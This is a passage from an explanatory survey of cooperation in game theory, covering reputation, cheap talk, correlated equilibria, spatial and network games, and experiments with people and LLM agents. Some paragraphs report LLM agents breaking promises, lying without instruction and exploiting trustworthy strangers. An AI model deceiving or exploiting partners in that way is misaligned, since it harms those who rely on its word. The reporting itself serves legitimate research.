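A player may recognise a partner and still not know what kind of player the partner is. Game theorists treat this as a game of incomplete information, in which each player is randomly given a type at the start, such as "always defects". Players know only their own type. They start with probabilities for the other players' types and revise them after seeing moves.

In the two-player donation game, a patient player can risk cooperating even with a partner who is probably a permanent defector. Cooperation requires a 50% chance that the partner uses grim trigger at δ = 1/2, but only about 6% at δ = 0.9. The player learns which type the partner is after one round, because a permanent defector defects immediately.

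Pei points out that, among anonymous strangers, Ellison's amnesty can fail if some players always defect. After an amnesty, a player who has met many defectors may conclude that they are common and see no reason to cooperate again.

Hidden types can also help cooperation. A selfish player whose partner thinks they might be a natural cooperator can gain by cooperating until near the end of a game of known length. In *Cooperation without Reputation*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996) tested this explanation against altruism by comparing one-shot games, where a reputation is worthless, with finitely repeated ones. They concluded that neither was enough by itself.

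### LLM agents with records and gossip

In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), groups of ten agents based on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 played a ten-round public goods game. After each round, the agents saw either everyone's individual contribution or only the group's average. In the baseline condition, agents who saw only the average started by contributing about 55% of their wealth, and this share fell by about 3 percentage points a round. Showing individual contributions roughly cancelled the decline. Including programs that always contributed everything also raised cooperation. But when the agents then played a single round with nine strangers and no history, most reverted to self-interest.

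Agents can respond to a stranger's reputation even when doing so can't raise their own payoff. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five small open models play one-round prisoner's dilemmas against strangers with image scores (a measure of reputation) between −5 and 5. Models trained to reason step by step cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and the other models 37 points more often. Telling the models that future opponents would see their choice raised cooperation by 12 points among the reasoning models and 4 points among the others. When choices were private, the reasoning models sometimes defected more often against a stranger with the top score than against one a point below, which suggests that they took advantage of the strangers they could trust most.

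Zhu and colleagues used gossip instead of a score. Their agents played the donation game with δ = 0.99 and never met the same partner twice, so they could not retaliate directly. After each move, the recipient could post a comment about the donor that everyone could read. The table shows how often the agents cooperated.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
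| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, not reasoning | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 69% |

Zhu and colleagues prove that without gossip, defecting is the only equilibrium in their game. This doesn't contradict Kandori, because in an endless game where no pair meets twice, contagion keeps spreading to new strangers and never gets back to the person who started it. With gossip, cooperation is an equilibrium when δ is at least c/b, but so is universal defection, so the agents still had to find the better equilibrium.

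Cooperation dropped sharply when Zhu and colleagues limited gossip to a 1 or a 0 and didn't say which was good. Two attackers who always defected, praised each other and slandered everyone else usually earned less than the other agents, because those agents checked the gossip against their own experience.

### Copies and look-alikes

Software agents can know that they are copies of each other, which people almost never can. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) told models in a 20-round public goods game that their opponent was either "another AI agent" or the same model, though it was in fact a different model. When both players had instructions to put the common good first, the "same model" label lowered average contributions by 0.4 to 2.8 points out of 10. When both had instructions to be selfish, it raised them by 2.0 to 3.3 points. The label's effect depended heavily on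 the rest of the prompt. After the researchers reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules each round and no longer asked for reasons, no average moved by more than 1.3 points in any pairing.

Sinishaw and colleagues had thirteen models play one-shot games with actual copies of themselves, without communicating, and told them they were playing copies. A score of 0 meant doing as well as the worst symmetric equilibrium, and 1 meant the best joint outcome. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of seven types of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and a game where the players want to match but prefer different options. The scores don't measure how much telling the models about their partner contributed, because they compare the models with equilibrium play and not with the same models left uninformed.

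Being copies can also hurt players in a game that rewards choosing different actions, because two copies that see the same information and reason the same way tend to make the same choice. In one such game, several open-weight models scored below −0.5, where −1 is the worst joint outcome. Copies would need something to tell them apart, such as the turn-taking plan in the three-player Minority Game.

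Kundu and colleagues studied the cases between stranger and copy by telling nine models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma that the other agent's decision-making was from 0% to 100% similar to their own. Suppose a player treats the similarity s as the chance that the other will make the same change of plan. If both were going to defect, a player who switches to cooperation loses c and gains b with probability s, so the expected gain covers the loss when s is at least c/b. The formula is the same as for repeated play, with s in place of δ. The study's payoffs correspond to b = 2 and c = 1, so the threshold is 50%.

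Six of the nine models never cooperated at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 70% of cases, and never cooperated at 100%. When the researchers raised b to 5 and then to 9, which lowers the threshold to 20% and 11% respectively, three of the five retested models cooperated almost always once similarity reached 10–30%.

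Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Under evidential decision theory, a player's own choice is evidence of what a similar player will do. Under causal decision theory, the similarity is irrelevant because the choice doesn't affect what the other player does, so a player should defect even against a copy.

A similarity score is also only as informative as the comparison that produced it. Kundu and colleagues told the models that some scores came from comparing coin tosses or die rolls, but Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated based on those scores.

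Programs that can read each other's source code don't have to rely on a score. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes two such programs for the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so it defects against a program that differs only in formatting. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots provably cooperate even if their code differs, and no program can exploit a FairBot.

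## Communication between players

Lawlor and colleagues classify communication as either possible or not possible. "Possible" covers many rules, because a designer must also choose who hears a message, when players can send one, what it may contain, whether sending it lowers their payoff, and whether it commits them to anything.

| Setting | Some of the choices |
|---|---|
| Audience | One partner, the whole group, or a mediator who speaks to each player separately |
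| Timing | Once before the game, or in every round |
| Content | Free text, a fixed menu, or comments on third parties (such as the gossip in the previous section) |
| Cost | Free, or deducted from the sender's payoff |
| Commitment | None, a penalty for breaking a promise, or full enforcement |

The last two settings directly change the donation game's threshold. Suppose both players promise to cooperate, and a player who breaks the promise pays a penalty p. The first defection then earns 3 − p instead of 3, so the threshold falls from c/b to (c − p)/(b − p). With p = 0.5 it is 0.2 instead of 0.33, and once p reaches 1 the players can cooperate even in a one-shot game. Charging for messages raises the threshold, to 0.4 if players must each pay 0.5 for a message in every round to keep cooperation going.

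Most research concerns cheap talk, which means messages that cost nothing, bind no one and can't be verified.

### When a message is credible

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that free messages can affect the outcome of a game, though they don't always lead to a good one. The messages don't change payoffs directly, but listeners may act on them, and those actions change payoffs. Suppose an employer wants to give a demanding job to an able worker and an easier job to a less able one. If each kind of worker prefers the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie about her ability, so the employer can believe her. If every worker wants the demanding job, all of them will claim to be able, and the claim is uninformative. If workers want to exaggerate only slightly, vague messages can still be informative. When a worker can report only "high" or "low" ability, she can't exaggerate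 slightly, and exaggerating a lot might get her a job she can't do.

Even when nobody has a reason to lie, there is a "babbling" equilibrium in which listeners ignore every message and speakers have no reason to make their messages informative. Adding a channel whose messages don't directly affect payoffs therefore never removes an outcome that the players could sustain without it. Farrell and Rabin think babbling is implausible among people who share a language, because listeners start from a message's usual meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

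There are two tests for messages about plans. A message is self-committing if a speaker who expects to be believed then wants to carry it out. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "I'm going to the Italian restaurant" passes both tests when two friends only want to eat together. "I will cooperate" fails both in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In the donation game, for example, the speaker gains 1 by defecting, whatever the listener believes, and gains 3 if the listener cooperates, whatever the speaker plans to do.

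The game theorist Robert Aumann described a harder case in 1990, in which a message passes only one test. Two hunters each choose between stag and rabbits:

| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Player hunts stag | 9 | 0 |
| Player hunts rabbits | 8 | 7 |

"I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag does better by hunting stag too. But a hunter who plans to catch rabbits also wants the other to hunt stag, since that raises his own payoff from 7 to 8. Both kinds of hunter would therefore send the message, so Aumann concluded that it proves nothing about what the sender will do. Hunting stag is worth the risk only if the other hunter is at least 7/8 likely to do the same.

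Farrell and Rabin found this argument forceful but suspected that talk would still help the hunters a good deal. *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998) tested this by letting one player in each pair send a message. After a message proposing the efficient choice, players made that choice 94% of the time, compared with 35% without messages. The advantage largely disappeared when senders had to choose their move before sending their message. Aumann's argument holds up better under that order, because a sender who has already chosen rabbits can use the message only to lure the other player.

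Repeated cooperation is a stag hunt too, because cooperating is the better choice only if the partner is likely enough to be using grim trigger. The proposal "let's both cooperate until someone defects" is self-committing, but it is not self-signalling, because a permanent defector would also like the partner to accept it. Farrell and Rabin make the same point about firms that invite rivals to restrict output. They add that such an invitation would be self-signalling if the punishment left a cheat worse off than if nobody had ever cooperated. No punishment in the donation game can do that, because a player who always defects never gets less than 0, the payoff when nobody cooperates.

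Communication doesn't lower the threshold either when players see all past moves and can already observe a shared random signal. Awaya and Krishna (2019) note in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games* that public messages then leave the set of subgame-perfect equilibrium payoffs unchanged at any discount factor. Messages can only affect which equilibrium the players reach.

### Shared random signals

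Suppose two friends want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a boxing match. If they go to the same event, the one who prefers it gets a payoff of 2 and the other gets 1. If they go to different events, both get 0. If they can't coordinate, the symmetric equilibrium is for each to choose their own favourite with probability 2/3, which gives each an average of 2/3. If they both see the same coin toss and choose opera on heads and boxing on tails, each averages 1.5, and neither gains by ignoring the coin if the other follows it.

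The two friends can also simulate a coin toss by talking. Each says "odd" or "even" at the same moment, and they go to the opera if the words match and to the boxing if they don't. Neither can bias the result as long as the other picks at random. Farrell and Rabin doubt that people would do this. They expect each friend to argue for a favourite, which can leave the pair stuck, like two pedestrians who keep stepping aside in the same direction. They cite a 1989 experiment by Russell Cooper and others in which one-way messages coordinated players much better than two-way messages.

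Players can earn more with private signals than with a public coin toss. In one version of the snowdrift game, two players earn 6 each if both give way. If only one gives way, that player earns 2 and the other 7, and if neither does, both earn 0. If they toss a coin to decide who gives way, each earns 4.5 on average. A mediator could instead pick "both give way", "only A gives way" or "only B gives way" with equal probability, and tell each player only their own part. A player told to stand firm knows that the other will give way, and earns 7 by obeying instead of 6 by giving way. A player told to give way thinks the other is equally likely to do either, and expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from standing firm. Both therefore do best to follow the advice if the other does, and each earns 5 on average.

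This is a correlated equilibrium, and it depends on neither player knowing what the other was told. A player who learned that the other had also been told to give way would stand firm. In an ordinary two-player conversation, both players hear everything, so a simulator needs a third party with private channels to represent this case.

Awaya and Krishna point out that talk before a one-shot game can't produce payoffs outside the set of correlated equilibrium payoffs. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection, because no player would follow advice to cooperate.

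### Comparing noisy evidence

Talk can create new equilibria when players can't see each other's moves and each has different evidence about them. Awaya and Krishna show this with the donation game's payoffs (b = 3, c = 1). After each round, each player privately sees a signal, say a red or green light. Each light is red half the time, whatever the players did. If both cooperated, the lights match, say, 98% of the time. Otherwise they match half the time.

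Two inspectors who test the same shipments would produce evidence like this. A careful inspector nearly always reaches the right verdict and a lazy one guesses, so the two inspectors' verdicts usually agree only if both are careful.

Without communication, the players can't cooperate at any discount factor δ. A player's own light is equally likely to be red whether the partner cooperated or defected, so the player can't tell when to punish.

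If the players can talk, both announce their colours after every round. They cooperate as long as the announcements have always matched, and defect forever after a mismatch. Defecting raises the chance of a mismatch, and so of punishment, from 2% to 50%. If V is the total value of cooperating, then V = 2 + 0.98δV, and cooperation holds when V ≥ 3 + δV/2, which requires δ to be at least about 0.52. This threshold approaches 1/2 as accidental mismatches become rarer. It is above the usual 1/3 because half of all defections go unpunished.

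The players also have reason to announce their colours truthfully. If a player has cooperated, lying would raise the chance of a mismatch from 2% to 98%, and if they have defected, the chance is 50% whatever they announce. Accidental mismatches end cooperation after 50 rounds on average, so the payoff stays a little below 2, at 1.94 when δ = 0.6.

Talk doesn't help if the lights match 98% of the time only when both players defect. A player who defects against a cooperator can announce a random colour, and the two announcements will match half the time, just as they would if both had cooperated. Comparing evidence works only if defection makes it match less often.

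Awaya's *Private Monitoring and Communication in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) shows that the result can hold even when each player's signal is informative on its own. In one example, with payoffs equal to a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, events arrive at random and each player may or may not notice them. A player notices events at a rate of 0.2 when both cooperate and 0.205 when one defects, a difference too small to support punishment. But events noticed by only one player are ten times as common when one defects. If players can change their moves often enough, mutual defection is the only equilibrium without communication, but communication supports an equilibrium with a payoff of at least 0.89, compared with 1 for full cooperation.

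These results are for a fixed level of patience. Sugaya (2011) proved that, in almost all repeated games where players have enough possible private signals, sufficiently patient players can sustain the folk theorem's payoffs without communicating. The theorem doesn't cover Awaya and Krishna's example with the lights, because a player's moves there don't affect what the partner sees.

### Experiments with people

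People respond to talk even where theory predicts no effect. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combines 45 estimates of communication's effect on cooperation and finds an average of 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation followed a bell curve, the average participant who could communicate would be more cooperative than about five-sixths of those who couldn't. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages. It was stronger in larger groups, and there was no significant difference between talking before a repeated game and talking during it.

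A newer meta-analysis, *Institutions and cooperation*, covers 229,528 participants. Among nine features of the games' rules, communication and sanctions (rewards and punishments) raised cooperation most. The evidence that group size matters was inconsistent.

Farrell and Rabin suggest that many people get extra satisfaction from cooperating with a cooperator, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. People also lie less than theory predicts. A player who feels guilty about breaking a promise effectively incurs the penalty p, and in the donation game, guilt equivalent to losing 1 point is enough to sustain cooperation even when the game is played once.

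### Talking with an AI partner

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) studied 234 people, most of whom played with GPT-5.2 and knew that their partner was an AI. Each person played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. The payoffs were 37, 30, 17 and 0, so cooperation can be sustained when the chance of another round is at least 0.35, a threshold close to the donation game's. Cooperating earns more than always defecting only if a player thinks their partner is at least 27% likely to use grim trigger.

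| Partner | Chat | Participants | Rounds in which the participant cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | None | 54 | 49% |
| AI | Before each game | 72 | 84% |
| AI | Before every round | 54 | 85% |
| Person | Before every round | 54 | 76% |

In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, chatting every round did no better than chatting once (p = 0.89). Dvorak and Fehrler's *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, whose payoffs they adopted, had found that repeated chat between people brought a gain of about 11 percentage points. Players in that earlier experiment saw each other's moves through signals that were wrong 10% of the time, so they had more misunderstandings to clear up. People playing with GPT-5.2 also had little to repair, because it cooperated in the first round of at least 89% of games in each condition, and when cooperation broke down, the human had usually defected first.

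Participants cooperated 8 points more with the AI than with a person, but the gap was marginally significant (p = 0.051) and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. The no-chat and human-partner sessions took place in Birmingham and the other AI sessions in Lancaster. Differences between the two student populations could plausibly explain the 8-point gap and part of the 35-point gap between chat and no chat, but hardly all of the latter.

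Anwar and Georgalos also compared messages with the moves that followed. When speakers in the AI conditions promised to cooperate if their partner did, they kept their word in 94–98% of cases, but they carried out threats to punish in only half of the 108 cases where the partner had defected. These figures include the AI's own messages. When people talked to each other, the median message was two words long, and only 3% of messages stated a rule for future rounds. Such short messages may still be enough to show that the sender means to cooperate.

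Making promises binding doesn't always raise cooperation. Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2013 experiment by Camera, Casari and Bigoni in which structured, binding promises did not raise it among strangers who could observe only the group's behaviour.

### LLM agents that talk to each other

In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube gave copies of Gemma 3, a small open model with 12 billion parameters, one of three instructions: maximise their own payoff (neutral), avoid exploiting others (benevolent), or try to mislead others (deceptive). Each pairing played 15 thirty-round prisoner's dilemmas, with and without messages, and 10% of moves were reversed at random. Agents wrote their messages after choosing their moves, the order that made messages least credible in Charness's experiment.

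Messages still helped honest pairs recover from accidents. After mutual defection, neutral agents returned to cooperation 22% of the time with messages and 9% without. Neutral agents almost never promised to cooperate and then defected, whereas deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises. Deception led to low payoffs in this game because a partner could stop cooperating with the liar. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the measured payoffs to simulate a population in which more successful types spread. Deceptive agents sometimes took over the population when agents could not send messages, but died out when they could.

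The results reversed in a four-player public goods game, in which each agent either harvested apples or cleaned up the waste that reduced the harvest. Harvesters shared the apples equally and cleaners got none. At least two agents had to clean each round to stop the waste from growing. The table gives average payoffs per round for groups with one deceptive agent.

| Other three agents | Messages | Deceptive agent | Each other agent | Group total |
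|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | No | 3.76 | 2.14 | 10.18 |
| Benevolent | Yes | 7.13 | 1.38 | 11.27 |
| Neutral | No | 3.92 | 2.03 | 10.01 |
| Neutral | Yes | 7.87 | 1.21 | 11.50 |

Messages raised the group's total, but the deceptive agent took more than the whole gain, so the other agents together ended up with less. The deceiver had promised to clean in 43% of the rounds when it harvested. The other agents cleaned more often when they could talk, and they couldn't keep the deceiver away from the apples without giving them up themselves. In groups that mixed benevolent and neutral agents, messages lowered the total because too many agents cleaned and left apples unpicked. The total fell from 9.38 to 8.38 with three neutral agents and from 9.19 to 8.67 with three benevolent ones. All these results come from one small model, and the deceptive agents were instructed to deceive.

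LLM agents can also deceive without that instruction. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for resources, attacked their neighbours and announced future attacks. Announcements lowered the risk of extinction but did not reduce fighting. Some agents made false announcements even when the prompt didn't give them permission to lie. Explicit permission mostly increased bluffs and diversions, rather than attacks on neighbours the agents had reassured.

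## Topology: who plays with whom

In a well-mixed population, every member is equally likely to play with every other. Most real populations are structured, meaning that some pairs meet more often than others. The simplest structured population is a lattice, a grid in which each player occupies one cell and plays only with those in the four or eight cells around it. A network is more general, joining players by links so that only linked players meet. The number of neighbours a player has, written k, is 2 in a ring and 4 or 8 in a grid. In an irregular network, a few hubs may have dozens of links while most players have two or three. Lawlor and colleagues' two options, spatial and non-spatial, leave out networks that have no geography, such as friends scattered across several cities.

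Players may also learn from people they never play with. *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a chapter of a textbook on simulating games, separates the agents a player plays with from the agents whose results that player sees when choosing a new strategy. A baker competes with the bakery across the street but can copy a successful one in another town. In the simulated population of 30 that played at tables of six, agents played within a table but copied from agents at all tables. Most models use a single network for both playing and learning.

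### Reciprocity on a ring

If players can choose a separate move for each neighbour, a network of donation games is a collection of two-player games, and the threshold on every link is still 1/3. Many models and experiments instead give each player one move per round that applies to all neighbours, which changes the result.

Suppose the players on a long ring use grim trigger and see only their two neighbours' moves. Mutual cooperation earns each player 4 a round. A player who defects earns 6 once and nothing afterwards, so the threshold for δ is again 1/3. But a player whose left neighbour has defected can't punish that neighbour without also defecting against the right one. Punishing earns 3 once and nothing afterwards, because the right neighbour then stops cooperating too. Continuing to cooperate earns 1 a round (3 from the right neighbour, minus 2 for cooperating), or 1/(1 − δ) in total,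 which is more than 3 when δ is above 2/3. Grim trigger is therefore an equilibrium on the ring only when δ is between 1/3 and 2/3. More patient players would rather keep cooperating than pass the defection on, much like the patient strangers in the contagion equilibrium.

Most research on topology leaves out reciprocity. Players either cooperate with all their neighbours or defect against all of them, and they change strategy only by copying others who earn more. The discount factor therefore has no effect, and the main question is whether cooperators survive.

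### Nowak and May's grid

Martin Nowak and Robert May's *Evolutionary games and spatial chaos* (1992) made this approach famous. In the textbook chapter's version of their model, each player scores 1 for mutual cooperation, a defector scores 1.85 against a cooperator, and all other payoffs are 0. Each cell plays once with each of its eight neighbours and once with itself. Then all the cells update at the same time, each adopting the strategy of the highest scorer among its neighbours and itself.

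In a well-mixed population, defection takes over. On the grid, clusters of cooperators and defectors keep expanding, colliding and breaking up, and from most starting points the share of cooperators fluctuates around 0.318.

A single defector in a field of cooperators earns 8 × 1.85 = 14.8. No cooperator can earn more than 9, so all eight neighbours copy it, forming a 3 × 3 block of defectors. Each corner of the block has five cooperating neighbours and earns 9.25, just over 9, so every cooperator touching a corner defects next and the block grows to 5 × 5. The defector in the middle of each side now has only three cooperating neighbours and earns 5.55. It touches no corner, and the cooperators in front of it earn 6, so it switches back to cooperating. The block keeps growing at its corners and retreating along its sides, which produces intricate symmetrical patterns. Corners grow only if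 five times the temptation payoff is above 9, and sides retreat only if three times the payoff is below 6, so the payoff must be between 1.8 and 2.

### The dispute over updating

In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance ran the same game on a 99 × 99 grid with one defector at the centre. When all cells revised their strategies together, they reproduced Nowak and May's pattern. When cells revised one at a time, everyone was defecting within about 100 generations, where a generation is the time in which each cell revises once on average. The same happened from every starting position with at least one defector.

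A straight front between cooperators and defectors shows part of the reason. If a whole row of defectors switches to cooperation together, the front stays straight and moves one row into the defectors' side. If one defector switches alone, the defectors on either side of it gain a fourth cooperating neighbour and earn 7.4. The player that switched then goes back to defecting at its next revision, because the best-paid cooperator it can see earns only 7.

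Huberman and Glance argued that societies have no common clock, so simulations that update every player at once may not describe anything real. They also considered the defence that simultaneous updating reflects how real people act on old information. In their simulations, cooperation rose as information became more out of date, but the results still differed from those of simultaneous updating.

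Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May (1994) replied in *Spatial games and the maintenance of cooperation* that their main results held in continuous time, when cells lay at random positions in two or three dimensions, and when chance partly determined which neighbour a cell copied.

The two sides' results are compatible because cooperation is much hardier at some payoffs than at others. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), in *Robustness and fragility*, changed the model with the temptation of 1.85 one assumption at a time:

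| Change to the model | Long-run share of cooperators |
|---|---|
| None | About 32% |
| 4% of revisions are random | About 15% |
| 5% of revisions are random | About 3%, nearly all from the random choices |
| Cells revise one after another | None |
| Cells don't play with themselves | None, or a few small clusters left from the start |
| Mutual defection pays 0.1 instead of 0 | None, or a few small clusters left from the start |

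They cite earlier work in which cooperation disappeared once about 15% of the cells failed to revise at the same time as the rest. But when they lowered the temptation payoff to 1.3 and made all four kinds of change at once, with 5% noise, more than half of the cells cooperated in the long run, up from a quarter at the start. Huberman and Glance's conclusion therefore holds for the payoffs they tested, but cooperation on a grid does not always require cells to revise at the same time.

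The donation game is among the milder cases. With b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator with eight cooperating neighbours earns 16. If cells don't play with themselves and all revise together, a lone defector first converts its eight neighbours, as before. The corners of this nine-cell block then earn 15, but every cooperator touching the block also touches a cooperator that earns 16, so the defectors never spread further.

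Lawlor and colleagues' list doesn't include the order in which players revise their strategies. This is separate from the order of moves within a game, since neighbours moved simultaneously in both camps' simulations. Any simulator that lets players copy each other has to use some revision order, and a programmer can choose one without noticing. In the textbook's code, each cell stores its next strategy in a second variable until every cell has chosen. If a program overwrites the old strategy immediately, the cells revise one by one, and at a temptation of 1.85 cooperation is zero instead of 32%.

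Even rounding can change who copies whom. At a temptation of exactly 1.4, without self-play, a defector with five cooperating neighbours earns as much as a cooperator with seven. Standard computer arithmetic gives exactly 7 when it multiplies 1.4 by 5 but not when it adds 1.4 five times, so the outcome can depend on how a program totals the payoffs.

### The rule b/c > k

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (2006), looked for a condition for cooperation to evolve that would cover many networks. In their model, a cooperator loses c for each neighbour, and each neighbour gains b. At every step a random player dies, and one of its neighbours fills the gap with a copy of itself, with probability proportional to its fitness. Biologists call this death–birth updating. Among people, it corresponds to a player dropping an old strategy and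 copying a neighbour's, with a bias towards neighbours who are doing well.

Ohtsuki and colleagues say that selection favours cooperation if a single cooperator among N players has more than a 1/N chance of eventually taking over, which is its chance when payoffs make no difference. On a network where everyone has k neighbours, they found that this happens when

b/c > k.

To see why, suppose a cooperator and a defector compete for the same empty place. The previous occupant gave both of them the same benefit, so the benefits they receive can differ only through their other k − 1 neighbours. Copies settle next to the originals, so cooperators tend to have cooperators around them. The calculation shows that, on average, the cooperator has exactly one more cooperator among those neighbours than the defector has. That extra neighbour gives it b, and it gives up c for each of its k neighbours,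 so its advantage is b − ck.

The rule depends on local copying. If players copied strategies from anywhere in the population, cooperators would have no extra cooperating neighbour, the difference would be −ck, and selection would never favour cooperators. Written as 1/k > c/b, the rule resembles the threshold for repeated play, with 1/k in place of δ.

The rule b/c > k assumes that the game has only a small effect on fitness and that the population is much larger than k. In a well-mixed population everyone is everyone else's neighbour, so the second condition fails, and selection opposes cooperators at any b/c. In simulations of 100 and 500 players, b/c > k was necessary but not always sufficient for selection to favour cooperators. The rule also worked on irregular networks when k was the average number of neighbours, though slightly less well on networks with large hubs.

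The condition also depends on how players copy strategies. Under imitation updating, a randomly chosen player keeps its own strategy or copies a neighbour's, again in proportion to fitness, and the condition becomes b/c > k + 2. The table applies both conditions to the donation game with b/c = 3.

| Network | k | Death–birth: b/c must exceed | Imitation: b/c must exceed | Is cooperation favoured at b/c = 3? |
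|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 2 | 4 | Only under death–birth |
| Grid, four neighbours | 4 | 4 | 6 | No |
| Grid, eight neighbours | 8 | 8 | 10 | No |

Under a third method, birth–death updating, selection never favours cooperation. A player first reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its copy then replaces a random neighbour. The competition is now between a neighbouring cooperator and defector. The cooperator still has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does, but the defector also has this cooperator as a neighbour. They therefore receive the same benefits, while cooperating lowers the cooperator's own payoff.

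On a ring of 100 players, passing the test means only that a lone cooperator takes over in more than one run out of 100. Failing it doesn't rule out cooperation when players copy each other in other ways. The eight-neighbour grid fails at b/c = 3, yet when players on the same grid always copied their best neighbour, defection spread from one defector to no more than nine cells.

Later work has extended the rule. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) covers networks whose links differ in strength, provided every player's links add up to the same total. The network then affects the outcome through its "effective degree", a measure of how many neighbours players have that accounts for the strength of their links. *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs* (Peña, Wu and colleagues, 2016) studies games with more than two players under death–birth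 updating. Its approximations suggest that networks promote cooperation more than well-mixed populations do in a large class of such games, and its simulations support this for rings and for random networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours.

### The snowdrift game

Two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Getting home is worth 3 to each, and both get home if either clears the drift. Clearing it costs 1, which they split if both shovel. Each driver earns 2.5 if both shovel and 0 if neither does. If only one shovels, that driver earns 2 and the other earns 3. Unlike in the donation game, the best reply to a defector is to cooperate, so a well-mixed population settles on a mixture of cooperators and defectors. At these payoffs the mixture is 80% cooperators, because both then earn 2.4 on average.

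Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported in 2004 that spatial structure often reduces cooperation in the snowdrift game. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators survive on a grid by forming compact clusters. In the snowdrift game, each player does best by doing the opposite of its neighbour, so cooperators form thin, branching threads exposed to defectors on all sides.

The effect depends on the updating schedule as well as the payoffs. Hauert's online EvoLudo tutorial, *Cooperation in structured populations*, includes a version in which each player's probability of cooperating can evolve. At payoffs where a well-mixed population cooperates about 30% of the time, a grid whose players all update together cooperates about 10% of the time. When the players update one at a time, the grid promotes cooperation. Huberman and Glance found the reverse in the prisoner's dilemma, where updating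 one at a time destroyed cooperation.

The copying rule also affects how much harm space does. In games with groups of five, EvoLudo finds the most harm when players copy neighbours in proportion to how much more those neighbours earn, and almost none under death–birth updating.

### Experiments with people

Theorists expected networks with hubs to be especially good for cooperation. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* describes simulations in which cooperators survived much better on such networks. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this with 625 people on a grid, where each had four neighbours, and 604 on a network where each had between 2 and 16. Every player chose one move per round to play against all their neighbours. Mutual cooperation paid 7,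 a defector got 10 from a cooperator, and everything else paid 0.

Cooperation averaged 36.8% on the grid and 40.5% on the network with hubs. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that people responded to their neighbours' moves and their own last move, but not to their neighbours' earnings. In the simulations, other players copy a cooperating hub because it earns so much. If nobody copies high earners, hubs lose that advantage.

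*Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation* (2014) seems to contradict this. Rand, Nowak and colleagues varied b/c and k, and found high, stable cooperation when b/c was greater than k. Cooperation declined when b/c was k or less, and also when they shuffled the players at random.

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues compared two fixed networks, while Rand and colleagues compared fixed links with shuffled ones and favourable payoffs with unfavourable ones. The results agree where the comparisons overlap. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues also had people play with links that changed every round, and cooperation on both networks was about 8 percentage points lower than with fixed links.

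The payoffs also differed. In Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' game, cooperating with a cooperator instead of defecting lowers a player's payoff by 3 and raises the neighbour's by 7, a ratio of 2.3, well below the grid's k of 4. Cooperating with a defector doesn't change the player's own payoff, so no single b/c describes the game, but the ratio suggests that the game was poorly suited to showing the effect that Rand and colleagues found. Rand and colleagues present their results as part of the reason earlier experiments found no benefit from fixed networks.

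When one move applies to every neighbour, conditional cooperators can't single out a defector, and, as in the public goods groups, a player with more partners is more likely to have a persistent defector among them. This mechanism is simpler than the theory's assumption that people copy their successful neighbours, and it would also make cooperation harder as k grows. The success of b/c > k in the laboratory therefore isn't evidence for that assumption.

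In Rand, Arbesman and Christakis's *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (2011), participants who could frequently change their connections dropped defectors and linked up with cooperators, and cooperation stayed high. It broke down when they could make changes only occasionally. Players who can cut links can punish one neighbour without harming the others, even if they must play the same move against every neighbour in a round.

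### LLM agents on networks

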